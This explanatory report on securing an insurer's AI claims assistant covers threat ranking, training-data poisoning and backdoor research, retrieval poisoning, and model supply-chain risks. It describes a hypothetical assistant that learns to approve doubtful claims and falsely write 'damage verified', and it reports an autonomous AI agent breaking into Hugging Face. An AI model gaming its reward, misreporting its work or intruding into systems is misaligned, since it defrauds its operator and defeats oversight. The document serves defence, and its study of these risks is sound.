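An imaginary insurer covers homes and their contents. A customer with a broken window can send its claims assistant a text, a photograph or a voice message. The assistant looks up the customer's policy, checks whether it covers the damage, and can approve payments of up to $500 on its own. Larger claims go to a human claims handler. The insurer built the assistant on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuned it on past claims.

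The best place to start is a drawing of the system with its trust boundaries marked. A trust boundary is a point where something passes between parts of the system that deserve different amounts of trust. The claims assistant has five important ones:

- Claimants' texts, photographs and voice messages enter the model's input. Anyone with a policy or a stolen login can send them.
- The model file and its supporting software come from a public website. The insurer knows which account posted them, and often not much more.
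- Past claims enter the fine-tuning data. They come from the insurer's own database and so look internal, but claimants and repairers wrote most of the text.
- Policy documents enter the model's input whenever the assistant looks something up. Staff write them, and some brokers can edit them.
- The model's decisions go to the payment service, where a bad decision becomes a loss of money. The payment service should trust a decision no more than the least trustworthy thing the model has read.

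At each boundary, the team writes down in ordinary words who is on the other side and what they could gain, and then looks for the matching taxonomy entry. A team that starts with the entries tends to list only the threats that have a code, and the insurer's most familiar problem, a claimant who sends a doctored photograph, barely has one. The nearest entry is image manipulation, which Cisco places under goal hijacking. But the fraudster does not need to hijack the assistant's goal, because the false evidence misleads the assistant while it does exactly what the insurer wants.

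The taxonomy is more useful afterwards, as a check for omissions. One of its 19 objectives is surveillance, which has a single subtechnique, the logging of sensitive conversations. Nobody on the team had considered the stored voice messages, in which people describe burglaries and injuries, or what happens to those messages when the insurer replaces the assistant. The team can also skip many entries, such as the threats between agents, because the insurer has only one agent. Most of the 25 content categories matter little in a conversation about a window claim, but the team should consider self-harm because some claimants will write soon after losing their home.

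### Ranking the threats

Chang and colleagues advise organisations to weigh their business priorities, appetite for risk, industry, legal duties and system design, but leave each organisation to do its own scoring. The severity levels in Cisco's add-on lists can't serve as those scores, because they describe a type of threat and not what this insurer would lose. A simple method is to estimate how often each event would happen in a year and what it would cost each time, and multiply the two. An event that costs $300,000 and happens once in five years has an expected loss of $60,000 a year. All the figures in this table are invented.

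| Rank | Threat | Stage | Nearest entry in the taxonomy | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wording that makes the assistant approve claims spreads among claimants | Operation | AITech-1.1, direct prompt injection | 0.5 | $200,000 | $100,000 | Product manager |
| 2 | The assistant tells customers the wrong thing about their cover | Operation | AISubtech-15.1.19, hallucinations / misinformation | 250 | $300 | $75,000 | Head of claims |
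| 3 | The assistant shows a customer somebody else's claim | Operation | AISubtech-8.2.2, LLM data leakage | 0.2 | $300,000 | $60,000 | Privacy officer |
| 4 | Claimants send doctored photographs of damage | Operation | AISubtech-1.4.2, image manipulation | 120 | $400 | $48,000 | Fraud team |
| 5 | The downloaded model file runs hostile code when the insurer loads it | Training | AISubtech-9.1.1, code execution | 0.02 | $2,000,000 | $40,000 | IT security |
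| 6 | A fraud ring files many small claims to teach the next model to approve them | Data collection | AITech-6.1, training data poisoning | 0.1 | $180,000 | $18,000 | Data science lead |
| 7 | A broker adds an instruction to a policy document | Operation | AITech-1.2, indirect prompt injection | 0.05 | $200,000 | $10,000 | Policy documents manager |
| 8 | Old voice messages leak after the insurer replaces the assistant | Retirement | AISubtech-16.1.1, logging sensitive conversations | 0.02 | $300,000 | $6,000 | Privacy officer |

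The top threat is expensive because one model handles every conversation. Wording that fools the assistant once will probably work again for the next customer, whereas a trick that fools one human claims handler may fail on another. The cost in the table is based on an assumed 500 payments of $400 before anyone notices.

Some of these estimates are much better than others. The fraud team has years of records on doctored photographs, and the head of claims can have somebody check a sample of conversations for wrong answers, but nobody at the insurer has comparable records for hostile model files. The table assumes one such incident in 50 years. At one in ten years, the expected loss would be $200,000 and the threat would rank first, while at one in 500 years it would be $4,000 and the threat would rank last. Because its fifth place means very little, the insurer should scan the file anyway,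 which is cheap, and use the ranking mainly to decide the order of expensive work.

The ranking also depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Suppose the insurer raises the payment limit to $5,000 and the typical fraudulent payment rises from $400 to $4,000. The expected loss from the top threat then grows to $1 million a year, even though the model has not changed. The team should therefore redo the table whenever someone expands the assistant's permissions, as well as on a fixed date.

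Every threat has one owner, even when other people have to do some of the work. For example, the product manager needs the payments team's help to set a daily cap on automatic payments, but if there is still no cap at the next review, the product manager has to explain why.

### Should one scheme cover both security and safety?

The second threat in the table is the assistant making mistakes about what policies cover, with no attacker involved. NIST's taxonomy of attacks would leave this threat out, while Cisco's gives it a code, as it does for prompt injection and stolen credentials.

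Cisco calls AI security and AI safety "inseparable" in its launch post, chiefly because attackers use one to reach the other. An attack on security, such as an injected instruction, often ends in a safety failure, such as a harmful answer. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend testing various jailbreak methods against every category of harmful content. The taxonomy's five jailbreak subtechniques and 25 content categories make 125 combinations. Two teams working separately might run only 30 tests, with the safety team asking a plain question in each of the 25 categories and the security team trying each of the five jailbreaks on some standard request. Both teams could pass a model that refuses plain requests for medical advice but gives it when the request uses one particular jailbreak, which is a good reason to plan the tests jointly.

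An integrated taxonomy also gives departments a shared language. When a customer complains that the assistant promised flood cover, nobody knows at first whether the assistant made a mistake or somebody altered a policy document. If the claims and security departments keep separate lists with different names, they may pass the complaint back and forth for a week. With one list, they can record the wrong answer straight away and add the cause when they find it.

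The argument for listing accidental mistakes separately from attacks is that they are found by different methods. For accidental mistakes, the insurer needs to measure how often they occur in ordinary use. If the assistant has 50,000 conversations a year and gives 250 wrong answers about cover, a random sample of 1,000 conversations should contain about five. Claims experts can read the sample, count the errors and check whether the next version makes fewer. The insurer would learn almost nothing from the same sample about a prompt injection that nobody has tried yet. To find one, it needs a tester who searches for the worst input, and a single success is enough to show the weakness.

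Fixing ordinary mistakes also reduces harm more predictably than blocking attacks. If the insurer fixes the causes of 90% of ordinary mistakes, it can expect about 90% less harm from them, because customers don't go looking for the rest. Fraudsters will switch to whatever wordings still work, so blocking 90% of those that trick the assistant into paying may hardly reduce losses. A single "AI risk" score that averages the two kinds of progress would be misleading.

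Cisco has itself argued for separation elsewhere. Its post *the domains and organizational functions of ai security*, co-written by the company's chief information security officer, treats securing AI and AI safety as two of five domains, alongside AI for security, AI governance and responsible AI. According to the post, the domains involve different threat actors and controls, and typically have different owners. The post also says that its scheme builds on the integrated framework, so Cisco evidently considers the two compatible. They can be, because a company can keep one list of threats and still assign them to different teams with different tests.

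The way Cisco joined the two is harder to defend. Chang and colleagues define objectives as the goals or motives behind adversarial activity, but they include harmful, misleading or inaccurate content among the 19. A wrong answer about flood cover therefore counts as an attacker's goal, even though they write elsewhere in the report that harmful output can occur without an attack. An executive who reads a summary of incidents by attacker objective could conclude that fraudsters caused 250 incidents last year, when they caused none.

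The insurer can correct for this by giving each incident two labels, one for the cause and one for the result. A jailbreak that extracts medical advice would have AITech-2.1 as its cause and AISubtech-15.1.22 as its result. The mistake about flood cover would have "no attacker" as its cause and AISubtech-15.1.19 as its result. The head of claims can then count wrong answers regardless of cause, and the security team can count attacks regardless of result. On balance, one list with two labels per incident seems better than two lists, provided the insurer keeps the testing methods separate.

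### A model that works against its operator with no attacker

The taxonomy at least has an entry for the result of an honest mistake. It is harder to classify a model whose training has led it to consistently do something its operator doesn't want.

Suppose the insurer trains the next version of the assistant by rewarding it for closing claims quickly without complaints. The assistant learns that customers seldom complain when their claims are paid, so it starts approving doubtful claims below $500. Because the insurer's reviewers look for a note that somebody checked the damage, it also writes "damage verified" in files where it verified nothing. This behavior results from the insurer rewarding the wrong thing, and nobody has tampered with the data, the model or the documents.

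Several entries in Chang and colleagues' appendix come close to describing this problem. Goal manipulation has the right subject, but its name implies that somebody did the manipulating. Reinforcement biasing and reinforcement signal corruption involve the feedback a model learns from, where this problem began, but both are forms of training data poisoning, and nobody poisoned the data here. Rogue agent introduction is about an agent that somebody brings in from outside. The false notes could count as misinformation, but that would cover only what the assistant wrote, not the payments or the reason for them.

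So the taxonomy has categories for some of the consequences but none for the cause. That limit would be reasonable in a catalogue of attacks, but it is odder in a framework that defines AI safety partly as alignment with human values. Cisco's earlier *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy* described safety as preventing harm from an application's unintended consequences, which fits the insurer's case quite well. Cisco's data sheet for AI Defense also lists "misaligned objectives" and "deceptive or unsafe emergent behaviors" among the threats to organisations, but the appendix has no entry under either name. By name at least, "rogue agents" on OWASP's agent list is a closer match.

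If the insurer called the problem a hallucination, it would choose the wrong remedy. It might add a better search of the policy documents, even though the assistant already knows what the policies cover and the reward is at fault. A red-team exercise could also miss the problem, because the testers would be trying to provoke bad behaviour that the assistant shows unprovoked.

The insurer should therefore add its own entry for an assistant that pursues its training target against the insurer's wishes, with a code that can't be confused with one of Cisco's. The head of claims could own the entry with a named deputy from the data science team, who would have to change the reward. To look for the problem, the insurer can have a claims handler recheck the damage in a random sample of small approved claims each month, either from the original photographs or by visiting the customer. The handler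 shouldn't see the assistant's notes first. If the share of bad approvals rises while the assistant's own figures improve, the insurer should suspect the reward before looking for an attacker.

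## Protecting training data from tampering

The insurer ranked training data poisoning sixth because it guessed that a fraud ring would try it about once in ten years. Its staff can do little to improve that guess, but the data science lead can find out how much tampering it takes to change a model and which checks are likely to detect it.

Tampered data can arrive in web pages, purchased datasets, labels, fine-tuning examples, user feedback, and the documents a running system looks up. How useful a check is at any of these points depends on how much bad data an attacker needs.

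### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier experiments on poisoning during pre-training assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran the largest pre-training poisoning experiments at the time.

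The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained every size on the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount as well. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The team designed the poisoned documents to create a backdoor, so that the model would write gibberish after a trigger phrase but otherwise write normally. They chose this behaviour partly because it can be measured during pre-training, whereas many other backdoors become measurable only after fine-tuning. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse.

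The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

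Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the team kept training an existing open model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the second backdoor, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most.

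Gibberish and a change of language are narrow behaviours, though, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated one, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more poisoned examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They inserted the poisoned documents directly into the datasets, so the study doesn't measure how hard it would be for an outsider to do this.

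### Why the count matters more than the percentage

If an attacker needed 0.1 percent of the training tokens, the share used in an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the attack would become harder as datasets grew. If 250 documents are enough for a dataset of any size, the attack becomes easier as datasets grow, because there are more places to put the documents and they are harder to find. The table assumes 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, as in the study, and 1,000 per ordinary document. Its last row goes far beyond the sizes anyone tested.

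| Training tokens | Poisoned documents needed at 0.1 percent | Chance that a reviewer who reads 10,000 random documents sees one of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 7,100 | 19 percent |
| 260 billion | 155,000 | 1 percent |
| 10 trillion | 6 million | 0.025 percent |

Reviewers would have to read about 720,000 documents from the 260-billion-token dataset to have an even chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. At a minute each, that would take 12,000 hours. An automatic filter is faster, but if it wrongly flags 1 percent of clean documents, it will flag 2.6 million of them. A filter that catches 90 percent of poisoned documents is still worth having, because the attacker must then supply 2,500 to get 250 through.

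The share of poisoned examples can matter as well as their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning that gives a model a hidden liking for some person, country or religion during fine-tuning. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, which is the same share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) likewise analyses the general loss of quality as a function of the share of corrupted tokens. A defender should therefore estimate both the number and the share, because a tiny share is reassuring about overall quality but doesn't rule out backdoors.

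### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

The main official advice on protecting training data is joint guidance from US, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) announced it on 22 May 2025, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the full text a day later. Most of the guidance is sound, except for its recommendation to add clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples when there are only a few. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, outnumbering them by even more made no difference to the attack's success.

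Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can make the poisoning more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in several settings in *Homeopathic Learning*, the simplest being a small classifier of handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on a 5, 6, 8 or 9, the classifier called it a 7 only 9.8 percent of the time. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set, with correct labels and no patch, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

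In the first dataset, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 has a patch and the label "7", so either the digit's shape or the patch could account for the label. The clean images rule out the shape, so the classifier learns to rely on the patch. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a simple regression model with this logic could explain all their results.

They found the same effect in language models. One set of 5,000 poisoned examples contained only lists of numbers, which a model instructed to answer in German had written for a user called Michael. A model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. One fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 clean lists for other users answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison questions. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7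 percent, but only under the system prompt that had accompanied the poisoned examples.

The effect is strongest when the clean examples closely resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger, and it needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Unrelated clean data doesn't produce the effect, and weakens it when added to a mixture that does. The experiments used fairly small models, but they undermine a natural way of testing a new dataset. If the insurer fine-tunes a trial model on a purchased batch of claims and finds nothing wrong, the batch could still cause trouble once it is mixed with the insurer's own claims, so the final test has to use the mixture that the real model will learn from.

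### Web pages and purchased datasets

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and users download the pictures later. When a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can replace the pictures. The joint guidance estimates that gaining control of enough pictures to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. As a cheap defence, the publisher of the list can compute a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the downloader can discard any picture whose hash doesn't match. The main drawback is that this also discards pictures that somebody has harmlessly resized or compressed.

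Wikipedia has a different weakness because it publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. A malicious edit made just beforehand can enter the copy even if an editor removes it an hour later. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. They advise collectors to randomise the order in which they copy pages, or to freeze edits until somebody has reviewed them. Both measures rely on editors noticing the bad edits.

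Ordinary crawled pages have no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. This would make tampering harder but would also exclude most rare material, such as photographs of an unusual type of roof. The agencies also advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid crawled datasets for now.

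Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comments would get through an ordinary data pipeline. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 crawled pages. About 71.9 percent of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13 percent, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters they used.

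The estimate is limited because Graf and colleagues put their text into saved copies of pages rather than live sites, some of which would have blocked it, and tested only one set of filters. Poisoned text that gets into the training data also may not change the finished assistant much. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poisoned text that made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens raised the preference for the brand it favoured from 52.5 to 71.5 percent. After fine-tuning on clean data, the model chose that brand 54 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for a model trained without the poisoned text.

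Developers could strip comments out before training, or compare copies of a page over time and distrust text that has just appeared. Graf and colleagues suggest both, but didn't measure how well either works. Stripping comments is simple, but it also removes any useful discussion in them.

The agencies recommend that data buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset is free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier can honestly sign it without having looked very hard. The buyer should also inspect a random sample. Suppose the insurer buys 20,000 labelled photographs of damaged homes and has a claims handler check 500 of them, at five minutes each. That takes about a week. If 200 of the photographs are bad, the handler is almost certain to see at least one, but if only 20 are bad, the chance falls to about 40 percent. Sampling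 is therefore more likely to catch a careless supplier than a careful attacker who tampers with only a few photographs.

### Labels, fine-tuning examples and user feedback

An attacker who controls the labels can mislabel some of the examples. The usual check is to have a second person label some of the items without seeing the first person's answers. If the insurer does this for a tenth of its photographs, its labelling bill rises by about a tenth. Disagreements will mostly be honest mistakes, but a labeller whose disagreements all favour one repair company deserves a closer look.

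This check does not detect attacks in which the labels are correct. NIST's taxonomy calls these attacks clean-label poisoning and gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but security software assigns the label. The insurer is in a similar position, because claimants supply the photographs and its own staff label them. Two labellers would agree on a subtly altered photograph, so the insurer also has to check the photograph's source.

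Fine-tuning sets are often small enough for people to read in full. At two minutes each, 5,000 examples take about 170 hours. An insurer can afford that, but reviewers will catch poisoned examples only if those examples look wrong. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), two automatic content screens flagged at most 2.25 percent of the examples in any of the datasets of false statements tested, although training on one type of false statement made a model misaligned. The same screens flagged between 76 and 99 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, also showed that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model. A screen for harmful content is therefore worth running, but a clean result is weak evidence that the data has not been poisoned.

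User feedback is riskier because strangers produce it continuously. The fraud ring's claims, once paid, would become training examples for the next model. The insurer can check how many of its training examples share a bank account, address or repairer, and limit how many it accepts from any one of them. With a limit of five per policyholder, a ring would have to pay premiums on 50 policies to get 250 examples into the data. Nobody knows whether 250 is the number needed to corrupt this model, but the limit raises the ring's costs whatever the number is. The limit also excludes some data from honest customers with several claims.

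The joint guidance also advises watching for sudden changes, on the theory that ordinary shifts in data tend to be gradual and attacks abrupt. This should catch an impatient attacker, but a ring that files three claims a month would look like a gradual shift.

### Documents that the system looks up

A poisoned document that an assistant retrieves can affect its answers without the model being trained on it. If a broker changes "flood damage is excluded" to "flood damage is included" in a policy document, the assistant can repeat the error to the next customer. This false statement differs from an instruction hidden in the text, which is a problem for input testing. A poisoned document is easier to repair than a poisoned model because once someone corrects the document, the assistant reads the corrected version.

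*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems. Defences against poisoning work at three points. Some filter documents before they enter the store. Others compare or re-rank the documents a search returns to isolate odd ones. The rest work while the model writes its answer, for example by combining answers from several documents so that one bad document can't determine the result. Some of these come with a mathematical guarantee, but only up to a stated number of poisoned documents.

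In 92 percent of the papers, researchers reported that their defence improved protection. Liu and colleagues don't conclude from this that the problem is nearly solved, because researchers almost always test their own defences, often against attackers who don't adapt. In one study without adaptive attacks, a filter caught every attack and raised false alarms on 1.5 percent of harmless inputs. In a different study, an attacker with full knowledge of the system got about 96 percent of poisoned documents past a detector. Researchers who study poisoning test adaptive attacks better than the rest of the field does, and they tested them well in about half of the papers on the integrity of answers.

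Every defence also has a limited scope. *RAGuard* (2026) combines a specially trained search step with a filter on the search results. It doesn't cover an attacker who floods the store with irrelevant documents to bury the right one. The filter can act only on documents the search finds.

The insurer should first require a second employee to approve each change that a broker makes to a policy document, which would add a few minutes per edit. No study in the survey by Liu and colleagues measured this rule, but it addresses the insurer's actual weakness. A company whose assistant searches the open web can't use this rule and has to rely more on the filters.

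### The general controls and the evidence for them

Some controls apply to several kinds of data. The evidence for them varies a lot.

| Control | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Judgement | Staff time to keep it complete |
| Hashes and signed versions | Mathematically strong for changes made after signing | Little computing, but careful handling of signing keys |
| Deduplication | Measured against planted comments, with no effect | Computing |
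| Outlier checks | Measured, with poor results on well-disguised poison | Loss of unusual but genuine data |
| Holding back new data | Judgement | A model that is months out of date |
| Canary tests | Measured for general misbehaviour, weak for hidden triggers | A test run for every new version |
| Retraining from a good version | Sound if the version is older than the tampering | Storage and another training run |

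A source list records where each dataset came from, when it arrived, who approved it and which models were trained on it. It is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. If an insurer learns that a supplier's photographs were doctored, it can use the list to find the affected models within minutes.

Signed versions make the list harder to falsify. The joint guidance recommends that an organisation sign each dataset when it arrives, and that anyone who changes the data sign the new version. The record should be append-only, so that people can add entries but can't quietly alter old ones. Before each training run, a program checks the signatures. The agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database if the check fails. A successful check shows that nobody has changed the data since it was signed, but it can't detect data that was already poisoned when it arrived.

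Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, should stop an attacker who pastes the same text everywhere, and it improves the data in other ways. However, Graf and colleagues found that it had no effect on how many planted comments survived.

Outlier checks rely on poisoned examples differing from normal ones. NIST's taxonomy describes several, including one that excludes an example if adding it makes the model less accurate and another that groups similar examples and looks for suspicious clusters. For paired images and text, *TraceGuard* (2026) proposes ranking examples by several features and removing those that consistently rank as suspicious. This doesn't require knowing how much of the data is poisoned.

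These methods work best against crude poisoning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones. Most filter settings found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data alone, including one whose filter was given a full description of the attack, and none reliably stopped the attack. They recommend combining provenance records, checks on the dataset as a whole, and audits of the finished model.

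Developers can hold back new data for a time before training on it. For example, an insurer might leave each claim out of the training data for six months, since investigators often need that long to spot a fraud ring. This is similar to holding Wikipedia edits until someone has reviewed them. The delay helps only if someone is likely to discover the problem before it ends, and choosing its length is a matter of judgement.

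A canary test is a fixed set of questions given to every new version of a model, so that a change in the answers gives early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes one with 72 open-ended questions. The test treats a version as dangerous if more than 6 percent of the usable answers are misaligned, compared with a background rate of about 1.4 percent. If all 72 answers are usable, five misaligned ones are enough to cross that threshold.

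Such a test takes little effort but, like other ordinary tests, will usually miss a backdoor. The insurer can vary the names, dates, repairers and photographs in its questions and compare the answers. This would reveal a model that approves anything from one repairer, but not one that responds to a phrase nobody thought to try. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of finished models sometimes detected their attack, but did worse when the attack had a trigger.

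If a test finds tampering, the safest repair is to go back to data and weights from before it happened and train again without the bad examples. Continuing to train on clean data is less dependable. Souly and colleagues found that this weakened their language-switching backdoor only slowly, and at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Retraining is manageable for the insurer, which only has to repeat its fine-tuning on past claims, but the developer of a foundation model could have to repeat months of pre-training.

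The insurer also has to know which version of its data and model to restore. If the fraud ring started filing claims in March but the investigators noticed in October, last month's backup already contains fraudulent claims. The insurer needs the February data and the model trained on them, so it should keep old versions for at least as long as a fraud can go unnoticed.

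## Checking models, software packages and tools from outside

Restoring old data and retraining helps only if the underlying model is sound. The insurer downloaded its open-weight model from a public website, runs it with software packages written by strangers, and connects it to another company's repair-price service. The insurer's AI supply chain consists of the outside models, datasets, packages, tools and services it uses. Each file that passes through this chain is called an artefact.

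Chang and colleagues sort supply-chain threats into four groups, which work well as a list of things to check.

| Group | Examples | Where the insurer would meet them | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| File formats | Files that run code when opened, hidden programs, altered templates | Opening the download | Safe format, scan |
| Altered models | Poisoned weights, malicious adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour), swapped parts | Before fine-tuning | Signature, backdoor tests |
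| Dependencies and distribution | Malicious packages, look-alike names, compromised registries | Installing software and connecting tools | Fixed versions, approved sources |
| Runtime effects | Unauthorised access to files or networks, stolen weights, tampered logs | Loading and running the model | Trial run on an isolated machine |

The fourth group mostly covers what happens after a threat from one of the other three succeeds, so the insurer would rather catch problems earlier.

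### Choosing and downloading the model

Anyone can upload a model to a public repository under a name similar to a well-known model's and copy its description. Download counts don't help much, because a program can inflate them. The insurer should follow the link from the developer's own website and prefer the original release to a version somebody else modified.

The owner of a repository can replace a file without changing its name. The insurer should therefore record the exact version, copy the files to its own storage and use that copy from then on. According to TechInformed's *NSA and Allies Issue AI Supply Chain Risk Guidance*, the NSA and its partner agencies similarly recommend a registry of verified model versions. They also recommend testing a model's performance at the start and periodically afterwards.

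Even the right page is only as trustworthy as the website that hosts it. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software and ran code on one of its machines. The agent then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. According to a later Hugging Face timeline, the agent was inside for about two and a half days and was powered by a combination of OpenAI models.

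Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. The company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts taken together pointed to a break-in. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but when it published the disclosure on 16 July it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

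A customer can check part of this independently. If the insurer had stored its model's hash in June, it could have downloaded the model again after the break-in and compared the two hashes. A company that downloaded the model for the first time that weekend would have had no earlier hash, so it would have needed one from the developer, which signing provides.

### How signing works

*Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), presents signing as a foundation for securing the supply chain. The usual procedure has five steps.

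1. The developer's program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The program writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest. Large models come in many files, and the manifest lets a buyer notice if somebody has swapped or removed one.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
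4. The insurer checks the signature, computes the hashes again from its own copy and compares them with the manifest. It rejects the model if a hash differs, or if a file is missing or unlisted.
5. The insurer loads the model only after all the checks succeed, and loads the same copy that it checked.

The insurer has to get the public key from somewhere other than the page that supplied the model. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the page can replace the model, the signature and the key together, and the signature check will still pass.

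CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) recommends checking signatures after training, before deployment and while the system is running. It also warns against assuming that in-house models are safe, because an employee with storage access could alter the weights and leave little trace. The insurer should therefore sign its own fine-tuned model as soon as training ends.

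Like a signature on a dataset, a signature on a model can't reveal anything that went wrong before signing. It doesn't show that the developer trained the model honestly or competently. If poisoned web pages gave the model a backdoor during pre-training, the signed model will still contain it. Anyone who steals the private key can also use it to sign any model.

A provenance record goes further by stating which data, code and machines the developer used. CoSAI recommends blocking the deployment of any model that lacks proper provenance. That is a good rule for models a company trains itself, but many developers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data, so the insurer would have few models to choose from. A more realistic rule is to require an identifiable developer and a signature or published hash, and to write down what the developer has not disclosed.

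### Why opening a model file can run code

A model's weights are numbers, which can be stored without any code. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, can save almost any Python object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and Python follows those instructions when someone loads the file. Some of them make Python fetch a function and run it with particular inputs. Legitimate model files use this to rebuild the model, but a malicious file can use it to run commands on the computer while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

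Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. The loading program copies the weights into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. But the user has to get the code that defines the model's structure from somewhere else, usually a well-known library. Some repositories supply their own code for this, which brings back the original problem. The insurer should choose a model that works without such code.

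Pickle remains common. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found pickle files in 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3 percent of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, but this figure covers only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the first includes older ones. New models seem to be moving away from pickle, but the old files can still be downloaded. Even among the new repositories, one pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

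Model formats described as safe can also fail. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, studied formats that represent a complete model as data, along with their security settings. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code, including some in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine-learning library. Their survey suggests that names like "safe mode" lead users to trust these settings too much.

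Files in a safe format can also carry unwanted contents. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. They used GGUF, a data-only format popular for running language models on ordinary computers. The largest group had a Windows program added after the last of the weights. The files also had altered chat templates. A chat template arranges a conversation into the single text that the model reads, so an altered one can add words to every conversation. The insurer should therefore read the template as carefully as its own system prompt. Five in three million is a very low rate, although a scan can only count the kinds of tampering it looks for.

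### How well file scanners work

A scanner examines a model file without loading it. Most scanners for pickle files compare the functions a file mentions with lists of safe or dangerous ones. This is difficult because harmless models sometimes use the same functions as malicious ones.

Qin and colleagues compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates in the table exclude files that a scanner failed to process.

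| Scanner | Files it could process | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, PickleScan would flag that file and about 287 harmless ones, and the people investigating the alerts would soon stop taking them seriously. Hugging Face's own labels also produce false alarms. Of the 8,859 files with scan results, it had labelled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues classed all 21 "unsafe" files as benign.

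DITTO works through the file's instructions without carrying them out, then asks a language model whether the file's use of each function looks legitimate. Its accuracy depends heavily on that language model. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Most of those 24 were harmless demonstrations of an attack. Qin and colleagues assembled the test files themselves, so DITTO may do worse on files collected by others.

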